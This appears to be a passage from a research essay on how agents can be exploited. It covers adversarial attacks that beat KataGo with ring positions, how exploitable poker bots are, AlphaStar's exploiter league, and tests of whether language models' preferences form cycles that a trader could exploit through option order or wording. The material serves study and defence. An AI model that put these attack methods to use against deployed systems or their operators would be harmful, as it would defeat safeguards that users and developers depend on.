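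So this inconsistency was costly as soon as someone exploited it, and people then corrected it quickly. It had probably lasted because they seldom met anyone who traded with them this way. People can apply what they learn to later deals, but a language model that starts each deal in a new conversation can't, so the same trader can use the same method again until the developer retrains the model or gives it a memory.

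Ordinary trading can have a similar effect without a money pump. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports memorabilia market one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since he assigned the items at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Inexperienced traders tended to keep whatever they had received, while experienced traders showed little or no such tendency. A follow-up experiment suggested that experience itself was an important cause, not just differences in who became a trader. People who cling to what they have miss swaps they would benefit from, like the committee that refused every pizza trade, but nobody can pump them with swaps they refuse.

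Company boards are an example of inconsistency that survives strong competition. Many boards decide by majority vote, and Bales points out that this can give them cyclic preferences, as in the Condorcet paradox. He infers that such cycles seldom cause serious trouble, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

A cycle could still harm a board in the wide sense of exploitation, because whoever sets the order of the votes can control the result. Suppose one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X. A chair who wants X can hold a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then a vote between X and Y, which X wins. A chair who wants Z can start with X against Y, which X wins, and then put Z against X, which Z wins. An outsider trying to take money from the company through a series of trades would have to get the board to keep reopening the same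 question, and boards usually have rules and minutes that make this difficult.

We can't use the survival of majority voting to measure how much harm these cycles do. Directors may rarely disagree in the way that produces a cycle. Competition may also fail to remove a harmful rule if most competitors use it, just as customers can't avoid a weakness that every AI product shares.

Bales makes a similar argument about democracies, where the state's preferences can change with the government. One government might start building a railway, the next might turn the route into a road, and a third might pay to bring the railway back. These reversals can cost far more than a few cents, yet countries keep holding elections. Elections also let voters remove a government that is doing badly, so a country that abolished them to prevent the reversals would lose something much more valuable than the money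 it saved.

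## Learning from game-playing programs trained to win

Voters and company boards can keep cyclic preferences because outsiders seldom exploit the cycles. A program that learns a competitive game faces an opponent in every training episode and loses reward whenever the opponent exploits a mistake. If training to win removes exploitable weaknesses, we should see this first in game-playing programs.

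Games test exploitation in the wide sense. A Go program loses because it plays badly in situations that an opponent can bring about. Preference cycles don't cause its defeats, since it has one clear objective, to win.

### What a best-responding opponent gains

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by playing the best possible reply to it. We measure this gain against what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. *StratFormer* (2026), which concerns programs that adapt to their opponents, writes it as

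exploitability(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*,

where σ is the strategy, BR(σ) is the best reply to it, v is the opponent's average payoff, and v* is the opponent's payoff under perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so that v* is 0. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 per round. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply breaks even.

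The opponent who always plays paper is more exploitable than the player they are beating. Anyone who noticed the habit could play scissors and win every round, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1. A player can therefore beat a particular opponent, or even most opponents, and still be easy to exploit.

Nobody can calculate the best reply to a strong program in a game as large as Go, so researchers train an attacker and measure how often it wins. That win rate is a lower limit on how exploitable the program is, because a better attacker might win more. For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't show that the program is safe.

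### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

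People had good reasons to expect a program trained through self-play to be hard to exploit. Mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that cannot be exploited, and any easy trick should come up in self-play and make the program lose games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this expectation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

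The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, though it had no access to the network's weights. Its own network started with random weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker used about 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

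The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

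Amateur players beat this attacker easily because it had only learned to produce positions that KataGo misjudges, and people don't misjudge them. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is a cycle in which strategies defeat which, not in KataGo's preferences, because KataGo ranks winning above losing throughout.

People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong programs.

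Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that people won't predict a capable system's large failures, but the ring was simple enough for amateurs to handle. The weakness persisted because KataGo never faced an opponent in self-play that built such positions on purpose.

### What happened when researchers tried to fix it

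In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own programme of training on ring positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker. The third was a new Go program built on a different kind of network, a vision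 transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo might misjudge large rings because its network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches.

None of the attackers in the table had played against the program during its defensive training.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
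| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
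| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work from the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But every defended program lost to some new attacker, often one that needed only a small fraction of the computing used to train the program (less than 5% for the separately trained attacker). The vision transformer's losses suggest that the type of network isn't the cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause.

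Once ring positions came up in training, KataGo quickly learned to handle those particular rings. It often failed again when the attacker changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though people find these differences subtle and hardly more difficult to deal with. Training more on a weakness therefore isn't enough to teach a general habit that prevents other losses if the network treats each variation as a new problem.

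Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible, because training a defence against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so a faster way of finding varied attacks would let a developer train against many more of them.

### Strong poker programs lose more than a player who always folds

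Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, poker players have to guess each other's cards. In 2015, researchers used over 900 years of processor time to compute a strategy for one simple two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The strategy is so close to perfect that they regard the game as essentially solved. No-limit poker, where players can bet any amount, is far too large to solve this way, so programs of that time solved a simplified version. They grouped similar hands, considered only a few bet sizes, and matched each real situation to the nearest simplified one.

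*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) used a method called local best response to measure how exploitable these programs were. Each time the program acts, the method works out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the bet with the highest expected payoff, assuming that nobody will bet again.

Suppose the program is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with a strong hand but 30% with a weak one. When it bets, the probability that its hand is strong rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the method's cards beat only the weak hand, it has a 25% chance of winning. With 400 chips in the pot and 100 to pay, calling gains an average of 0.25 × 400 − 0.75 × 100 = 25 chips, so the method calls.

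Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from an annual competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 of these units per hand. Each of the four lost more than 3,180 per hand to local best response, although the top three programs of 2016 had beaten one another by less than 24. The competition had ranked Slumbot above Act1, but Act1 was the least exploitable of the four.

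A fifth program used exact information about the cards but had learned to respond to only a few bet sizes. When opponents were limited to those sizes, a perfect opponent could have won only 90 units per hand, and local best response lost 536. When local best response could choose from 56 betting options, it won 2,403. The program had learned a nearly perfect strategy for the game it practised, but an opponent could beat it by making bets that weren't in that game. An evaluator who tried only the familiar bets would have wrongly concluded that the method had nothing to exploit.

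### Training partners that look for weaknesses

If training against ordinary opponents leaves a program with weaknesses, a developer can add opponents trained to find them. DeepMind did this in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Many of the game's strategies beat each other in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so a program that plays only its current self can repeatedly learn one strategy and forget how to beat another.

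*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies from earlier in training. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible, played against the whole league. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and "league exploiters" searched for strategies that would beat every player in the league. Once a main exploiter had beaten all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached its time limit, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it would search for a new strategy.

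The league also made the main agents play more often against opponents that were likely to beat them. In half of their games, they faced past players chosen with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's chance of beating that player and p is a positive number. If p is 1, a player that the main agent beats half the time is chosen five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Without this weighting, a rare but effective counter-strategy would have had little influence on training.

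In a simplified version of the training, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when trained alone, 1,693 when trained with main exploiters, and 1,824 when trained with both kinds of exploiter. On the rating scale that Vinyals and colleagues used, a player at 1,824 should beat one at 1,540 about 67% of the time. In the full training run, the exploiters did worse against the main agents over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit.

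AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this didn't directly measure how well it would hold up against people who could play it repeatedly and study its habits. Garisto (2019), a science journalist, reported that the AI researcher Dave Churchill thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. A later project, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and found that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than exploiters like AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's exploiters therefore probably missed some weaknesses.

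### Where matters stand in 2026

Self-play has continued to produce stronger programs at lower cost. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which won by a large margin against the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month public trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

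A two-month public trial gives people more chance to find a weakness than AlphaStar's anonymous matches did. However, KataGo was public for years before a program trained to attack it exposed the ring weakness, so beating people is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit. No newer Go program appears to have withstood newly trained attackers in a published test.

Such a test needs many different attackers, as work on other trained agents shows. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained agents with six different defences and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others. Some earlier studies had tried as few as 30 attackers, so they may have reported that a defence worked only because they had not tried the attackers that could beat it.

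Repairs also seem to fail in the same way outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Training the network against an attacker cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch, and most of its successful attacks exploited a different weak point.

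Training against attackers has had more encouraging results in games where the players' interests partly coincide. An attacker trained only to lower its partner's score can simply refuse to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore requires attackers to act as some rational player might. In a cooking game, one such attacker revealed that an agent relied on both cooks walking clockwise around each other. Agents trained against rational attackers were also more robust against new ones. Most of a general system's dealings will involve partly shared interests, so this method is probably more relevant to such systems than training for Go.

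### What a system that can reason might do differently

KataGo's weights don't change between games, so an attacker can keep winning with the same trick. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for the trick in the next game. A general system with a record of its past games could do this too. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the history of earlier hands to exploit weak opponents, while otherwise staying close to an unexploitable strategy.

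But adapting to an opponent can also make a system exploitable in new ways. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock half the time and the other two moves equally often for 100 rounds, and a system responds by always playing paper. It gains 25 points on average. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the system loses a point every round, and unless it notices the change, its gains are gone after 25 rounds. *StratFormer* warns that the best reply to a mistaken picture of an opponent can itself be highly exploitable.

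A language model can also act on advice. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell novices how to defend against a ring attack, whereas KataGo's developers had to retrain it on examples. But a warning helps only after someone has discovered the weakness. If a system estimates a 99% chance of winning, as KataGo did, it has little reason to reconsider.

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. The search relied on the same network that misjudged the rings, so it could correct the mistake only by looking far enough ahead to see the capture. A general system might do better by checking its judgement in a different way, for example by writing a short program to count a group's escape routes. In small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information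 Games* (2026) found that one method of extra reasoning even seemed to make the strongest starting strategies slightly more exploitable.

In other respects, a general system has a harder task than KataGo, because people can write anything to it, whereas a Go opponent can only place stones or pass. Go's fixed rules also make self-play useful practice. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers self-play in which one program sets software problems for another to solve. It argues that a clever enough problem-setter could earn its reward with problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

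Money pumps should be easier to resist than an attack in Go. An agent can see that three trades have cost it three cents just by comparing what it holds now with what it held before, and it needs no theory of the trader, whereas a Go program has to judge a complicated position correctly to see that the ring is in danger. The agent can also refuse to trade, while a Go player has to keep playing or lose. Even in poker, where folding every hand costs money, the competition programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand as they lost to local best response. An agent that refuses every trade keeps everything it has, but it is useless to a company that wants it to buy and sell.

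## Measuring whether a language model's choices fit one ordering

A company that lets a language model buy and sell needs to know which trades the model will accept. If the model's choices all fit one ordering of the options, that ordering predicts them, and there is no preference cycle for a trader to exploit. Researchers test for such an ordering by having the model choose between many pairs of options. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, and its answer can depend on which option comes first. The test has to allow for these effects, since they may be why some answers don't fit one ordering.

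### From answers to probabilities

The evaluator begins with a fixed list of outcomes, which settles in advance what counts as the same option. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. The model sees two of these, labelled A and B, and has to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. The choice is forced, because the model can't answer that it has no preference.

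Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so covering all of them would have taken more than a million answers. Instead, they started with a random selection of pairs and fitted provisional scores to the outcomes. They then asked mainly about pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had seldom come up.

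Using both orders matters because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. Suppose a model has no preference between a kayak and a horse, and answers A in such cases. If the kayak is always A, the model seems to prefer the kayak every time. Averaged over both orders, it picks the kayak 50% of the time, which correctly shows no preference.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, estimated the bias instead of averaging it away. They added a constant to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the log-odds of picking the first option are

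r(first) − r(second) + α,

where r is an option's score and α is the bias. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks, the estimated bias was so large that the odds of its picking the first of two equally attractive tasks were about 257 to 1.

Position bias can create cycles or hide them if the evaluator doesn't correct for it. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the order of each pair is random, every choice is in effect a coin toss, and about a quarter of all triples will form a cycle. But if A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, the same model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks like a perfect ordering.

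Wording can also affect a model's choices, so a careful evaluator varies it. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. For both models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores stayed highly correlated across these changes.

### Counting cycles and fitting scores

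With these probabilities, the evaluator can take three outcomes at a time and look for cycles. One method counts A as beating B if the model picks A more than half the time. Another uses a single answer for each pair, so it also counts cycles that come from noise. Suppose a model follows the ordering A, B, C, but only 90% of the time on each pair. Its single answers will form a cycle 9% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A model therefore gets a low cycle rate by this method only if its choices are decisive as well as consistent.

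The next step is to fit a random utility model, which gives every outcome an underlying score and attributes inconsistent answers to noise. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, each outcome has an average score μ and a spread σ. For every choice, the formula imagines drawing a score for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and spread, and then picking the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is

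P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both spreads are 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%.

With 500 outcomes, the formula has 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it could fit some of the noise in the answers. The evaluator therefore leaves some pairs out of the fitting and checks whether the scores predict the model's choices on those pairs. If the choices followed no ordering, the predictions would be right about half the time.

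Some inconsistencies don't produce a cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Its majorities fit the ordering A, B, C, but if A is better than B, then A should beat C at least as often as B does. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it picks A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 80%. Bradley–Terry scores would predict about 90%, because the log-odds for the first two rates, 0.85 and 1.39, add up to about 2.2. If the model picked A over C only 40% of the time, it would violate the condition and also have a cycle.

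Every random utility model satisfies this condition if the noise has the same distribution for all options. If the noise differs between options, choices based on a single ordering can violate it. For example, let A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used then predicts A over B 92% of the time, B over C 69%, and A over C 83%. The condition requires the last figure to be at least 92%, but C's large spread makes every comparison with C less certain.

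### Cycles are rarer in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest ones, compared with 25% for random answers. The fitted scores also became better at predicting choices on held-out pairs.

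They tested expected utility with gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model values gambles by their expected utility, its score for this gamble should equal the average of its scores for the two results. The average error was smaller in more capable models, though a small average could hide particular violations like the Allais preferences. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time, so the scores predict some behaviour outside multiple-choice questions, but fail to predict a good deal of it.

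A model faces no consequences for saying that it would like a kayak. Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and began work on it. The researchers cut this work off early to save money, but they didn't warn the models of this before they chose.

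On the questions, cycles were less common in models that scored higher on an index of general capability, with a correlation of −0.67. (A correlation of −1 would mean that cycles fell in a perfectly straight line as capability rose, and 0 would mean no linear trend.) But each model saw each pair only once, in a random order, so position bias could have caused some of the cycles. Leaving out the six most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. Leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation for the work tasks to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models left.

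Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. This is reasonable for predicting losses, since a trader can choose which option to list first. But the two causes have different remedies. A developer can deal with position bias by asking the model twice, with the options swapped, and accepting a trade only if both answers agree. This would not remove a cycle that appears in both orders.

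Position bias was also smaller in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When two questions were equally attractive, their average bias corresponded to picking the favoured position about 63% of the time, compared with 79% for models without reasoning. For work tasks, the figures were 64% and 92%. The reasoning models were also generally more capable, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability.

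Buchanan and Foster (2026) found similar results for financial choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another position could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third investment clearly worse than one of the original two could change the strength of the model's preference between those two. The ranking stayed fairly stable, and these effects changed a model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between the options.

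### Improving an outcome one step at a time

Most pairs of outcomes from a varied list differ greatly in desirability, like a kayak and a large fall in global poverty. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested smaller differences by taking outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turning each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a very poor electricity generator to an excellent one. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the ladders and GPT-5.5 to check them, and kept the 100 that GPT-5.5 ranked in the intended order and that passed two other checks.

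Each model then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If it prefers a better generator, it should pick the generator over a kayak at least as often after each improvement. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test. If the fifth rate were 45%, the series would fail because that rate is one answer out of 20 lower than the fourth. The researchers reduced random variation by setting the models to give their most probable answer where possible.

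The table shows what share of the 3,000 series passed for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models almost always recognised the better of two versions shown side by side. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked it 99% of the time, yet fewer than half of its series passed. Suppose the model prefers an excellent generator to a good one. If it picks the good generator over a kayak 90% of the time but picks the excellent one over the kayak only 85% of the time, it violates strong stochastic transitivity without having a cycle. If those rates are 60% and 40%, it does have a cycle, because it prefers the excellent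 generator to the good one, the good one to the kayak, and the kayak to the excellent one.

Larger models did no better overall. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed slightly more often without reasoning than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

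Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest. It made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Part of the GPT-5.4 models' gain may come from their choices becoming more decisive without becoming more sensitive to the quality of the outcome. For example, a model that always picks the generator, however bad it is, passes with seven rates of 100%. Ajayi and colleagues also measured the share of series with a statistically reliable upward trend. With reasoning, it fell from 86% to 77% for Nano, from 82% to 70% for Mini and from 77% to 66% for the full model.

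A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed 10.1% of the time. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny dip between two steps made it fail. Its rates still followed a rising curve about as closely as those of any other model, so the low pass rate is not good evidence that post-training created most of the order in the finished model's choices.

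Pass rates also differed by subject, from 39% for personal freedom to 89% for life and species in models with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues think this may reflect disagreement in the training data, since people argue more about freedom and religion than about whether species should survive. But there were only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion, so the differences may come from those particular ladders. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may not distinguish some neighbouring steps, in which case a reversal is weak evidence about its values.

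### One ordering or several

If a model's answers don't fit one ordering, they might fit a mixture of several, as in the example of the writers who disagree about holiday destinations. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven models that anyone can download. The models compared two items at a time, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants, or which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers used four wordings of the question, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options at random.

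They first calculated how large the violations of strong stochastic transitivity would be if each model had one ordering plus noise. In nearly all cases, the actual violations were too large for this explanation, and they remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

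This calculation assumes that the noise is the same for every item. As the example with unequal spreads shows, a single ordering can violate the condition if some items are harder to judge than others, so a violation doesn't rule out the kind of random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. But unequal spreads can't explain the choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman, if each reflects the model's majority answer. In that kind of random utility model, the outcome with the higher average is chosen more than half the time, so the majorities can't form a cycle.

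Chawla and colleagues then fitted a formula that treats each choice as a noisy one based on an ordering drawn at random from a set of up to five. It usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of orderings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas.

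Several models also needed more than one ordering for factual questions, where conflicting values can't be the reason. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. The model probably has conflicting information about Denver. A trader could profit from this inconsistency, but the loss would come from false beliefs about the city, not from incompatible preferences. Researchers who find the same pattern in questions about values should therefore check whether the model is unsure about the facts.

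A more recent test, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less evidence of mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models without reasoning judge which of two acts was morally worse. Between them, the acts violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. The researchers used six groups of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so they didn't need to ask each question repeatedly.

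In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the more probable answers fitted one ordering. Random choices between seven items would do so only about once in 416 sets. But only 8 sets (13%) followed an ordering with at least 90% probability on every pair, and only 13 (22%) fitted a mixture of orderings.

The orderings were unstable. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two acts in every question changed the ordering or the violations the researchers found. In one case, physical harm moved from worst to second from last in Grok's ordering.

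When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking that also fitted a mixture. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. This may help explain why Chawla and colleagues had more success with mixtures, because their fits combined answers from different wordings and orders. The two studies also used different tests. Wasson and colleagues checked whether a mixture could reproduce the probabilities in a set, while Chawla and colleagues checked whether it predicted new pairs better than one ordering did.

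Even if the mixtures are real, these tests don't show how long a model keeps to one ordering, because they treat each choice as a separate question. A model that picks an ordering at the start of a conversation and keeps to it would trade consistently throughout that conversation. If it picks a new ordering for every offer, a trader could sometimes lead it around a cycle within a single conversation. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by asking about all three pairs in one conversation and comparing the rate of cycles with the rate across separate conversations.

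### Few cycles and many reversals

A model can produce few cycles overall and still be very inconsistent about similar outcomes. Suppose it follows a fixed ranking of 500 outcomes, but chooses at random, with equal probability, between any two within 40 places of each other. A cycle among three outcomes is possible only if the middle one is within 40 places of both the top and the bottom ones. Otherwise, the top outcome always beats the other two or the bottom outcome always loses to them. Of the 20,708,500 possible triples, a cycle is possible in 734,400, and on average a quarter of those form one, which is about 0.9% of all triples.

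This imaginary model would therefore match the result of below 1% for the largest models in *Utility Engineering*, and it would choose as its ranking predicts on about 92% of all pairs. But it would choose at random between outcomes of similar value, and it could easily fail the ladder test whenever a generator was close in value to the outcome on the other side. The comparison is only rough, because *Utility Engineering* sampled more heavily from pairs with similar scores, which should make cycles easier to find than in triples picked at random.

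The experiment with questions had even fewer close comparisons. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into ten types and only compared questions of different types. The models had strong preferences between types, and typically picked their favourite over their least favourite about 97% of the time. The researchers never asked a model to choose between two requests for relationship advice, or between two factual questions, where a cycle would have been more likely.

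So more capable models are probably better at ranking outcomes that differ a lot, but the ladder results give no sign that capability alone makes them reliable on small differences. This is roughly what one would expect from reward training, which can leave cycles among items with nearly equal rewards. Each trip around such a cycle should usually lose the model little, although a trader may be able to repeat it. But Grok's change of ranking and the choices about Denver both involved large differences, so an evaluator can't assume that every reversal is between close alternatives.

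A random sample of pairs can show whether a model has a broad ordering, but finding cycles that a trader might use requires a different test. The evaluator should pick groups of outcomes with similar fitted scores and ask the model about them repeatedly, presenting each pair in both orders. An overall cycle rate will miss most of these cycles because such groups are a tiny part of all possible triples.

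### What forced choices leave out

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell objected in 2025 that forced choices can make a model appear to have preferences it lacks. A model that has to answer A or B will give some mixture of the two even if it has no preference, and the fitting procedure will turn that mixture into scores.

Low cycle rates are some evidence that a model's answers aren't arbitrary, because arbitrary answers would form many cycles and wouldn't predict choices on held-out pairs. But consistent answers may still have little to do with the outcomes. The choices of a model that always picked the shorter description would fit one ordering perfectly. A trader could exploit that model by describing the same item in fewer words each time and charging for the swap. Testing several descriptions of each outcome would reveal whether the choices depend on wording.

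Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias is how models express indifference when they can't say so. They found that even the strongest models sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped, and that this happened when the preference was weak. Averaging over both orders counted these answers as an even split, and the fitted scores then predicted held-out choices much better.

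We would also expect that result if the models had a habit of picking one position. The habit would decide the answer mostly when a model's preference was too weak to outweigh it, and averaging over both orders would cancel out its effect. A better test would offer "no preference" as a third answer and check whether the models pick it for the pairs where their choice depends on the order.

Even then, an answer of "no preference" could mean that the model is indifferent or that it has a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, and more capable models were more decisive. But telling indifference from a gap requires a small improvement to one option, like the dollar added to the egg. The evaluator also has to check that the model prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, because otherwise the dollar may not matter to it. The ladder test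 comes close to this, but it can't detect gaps because seven equal rates count as a pass.

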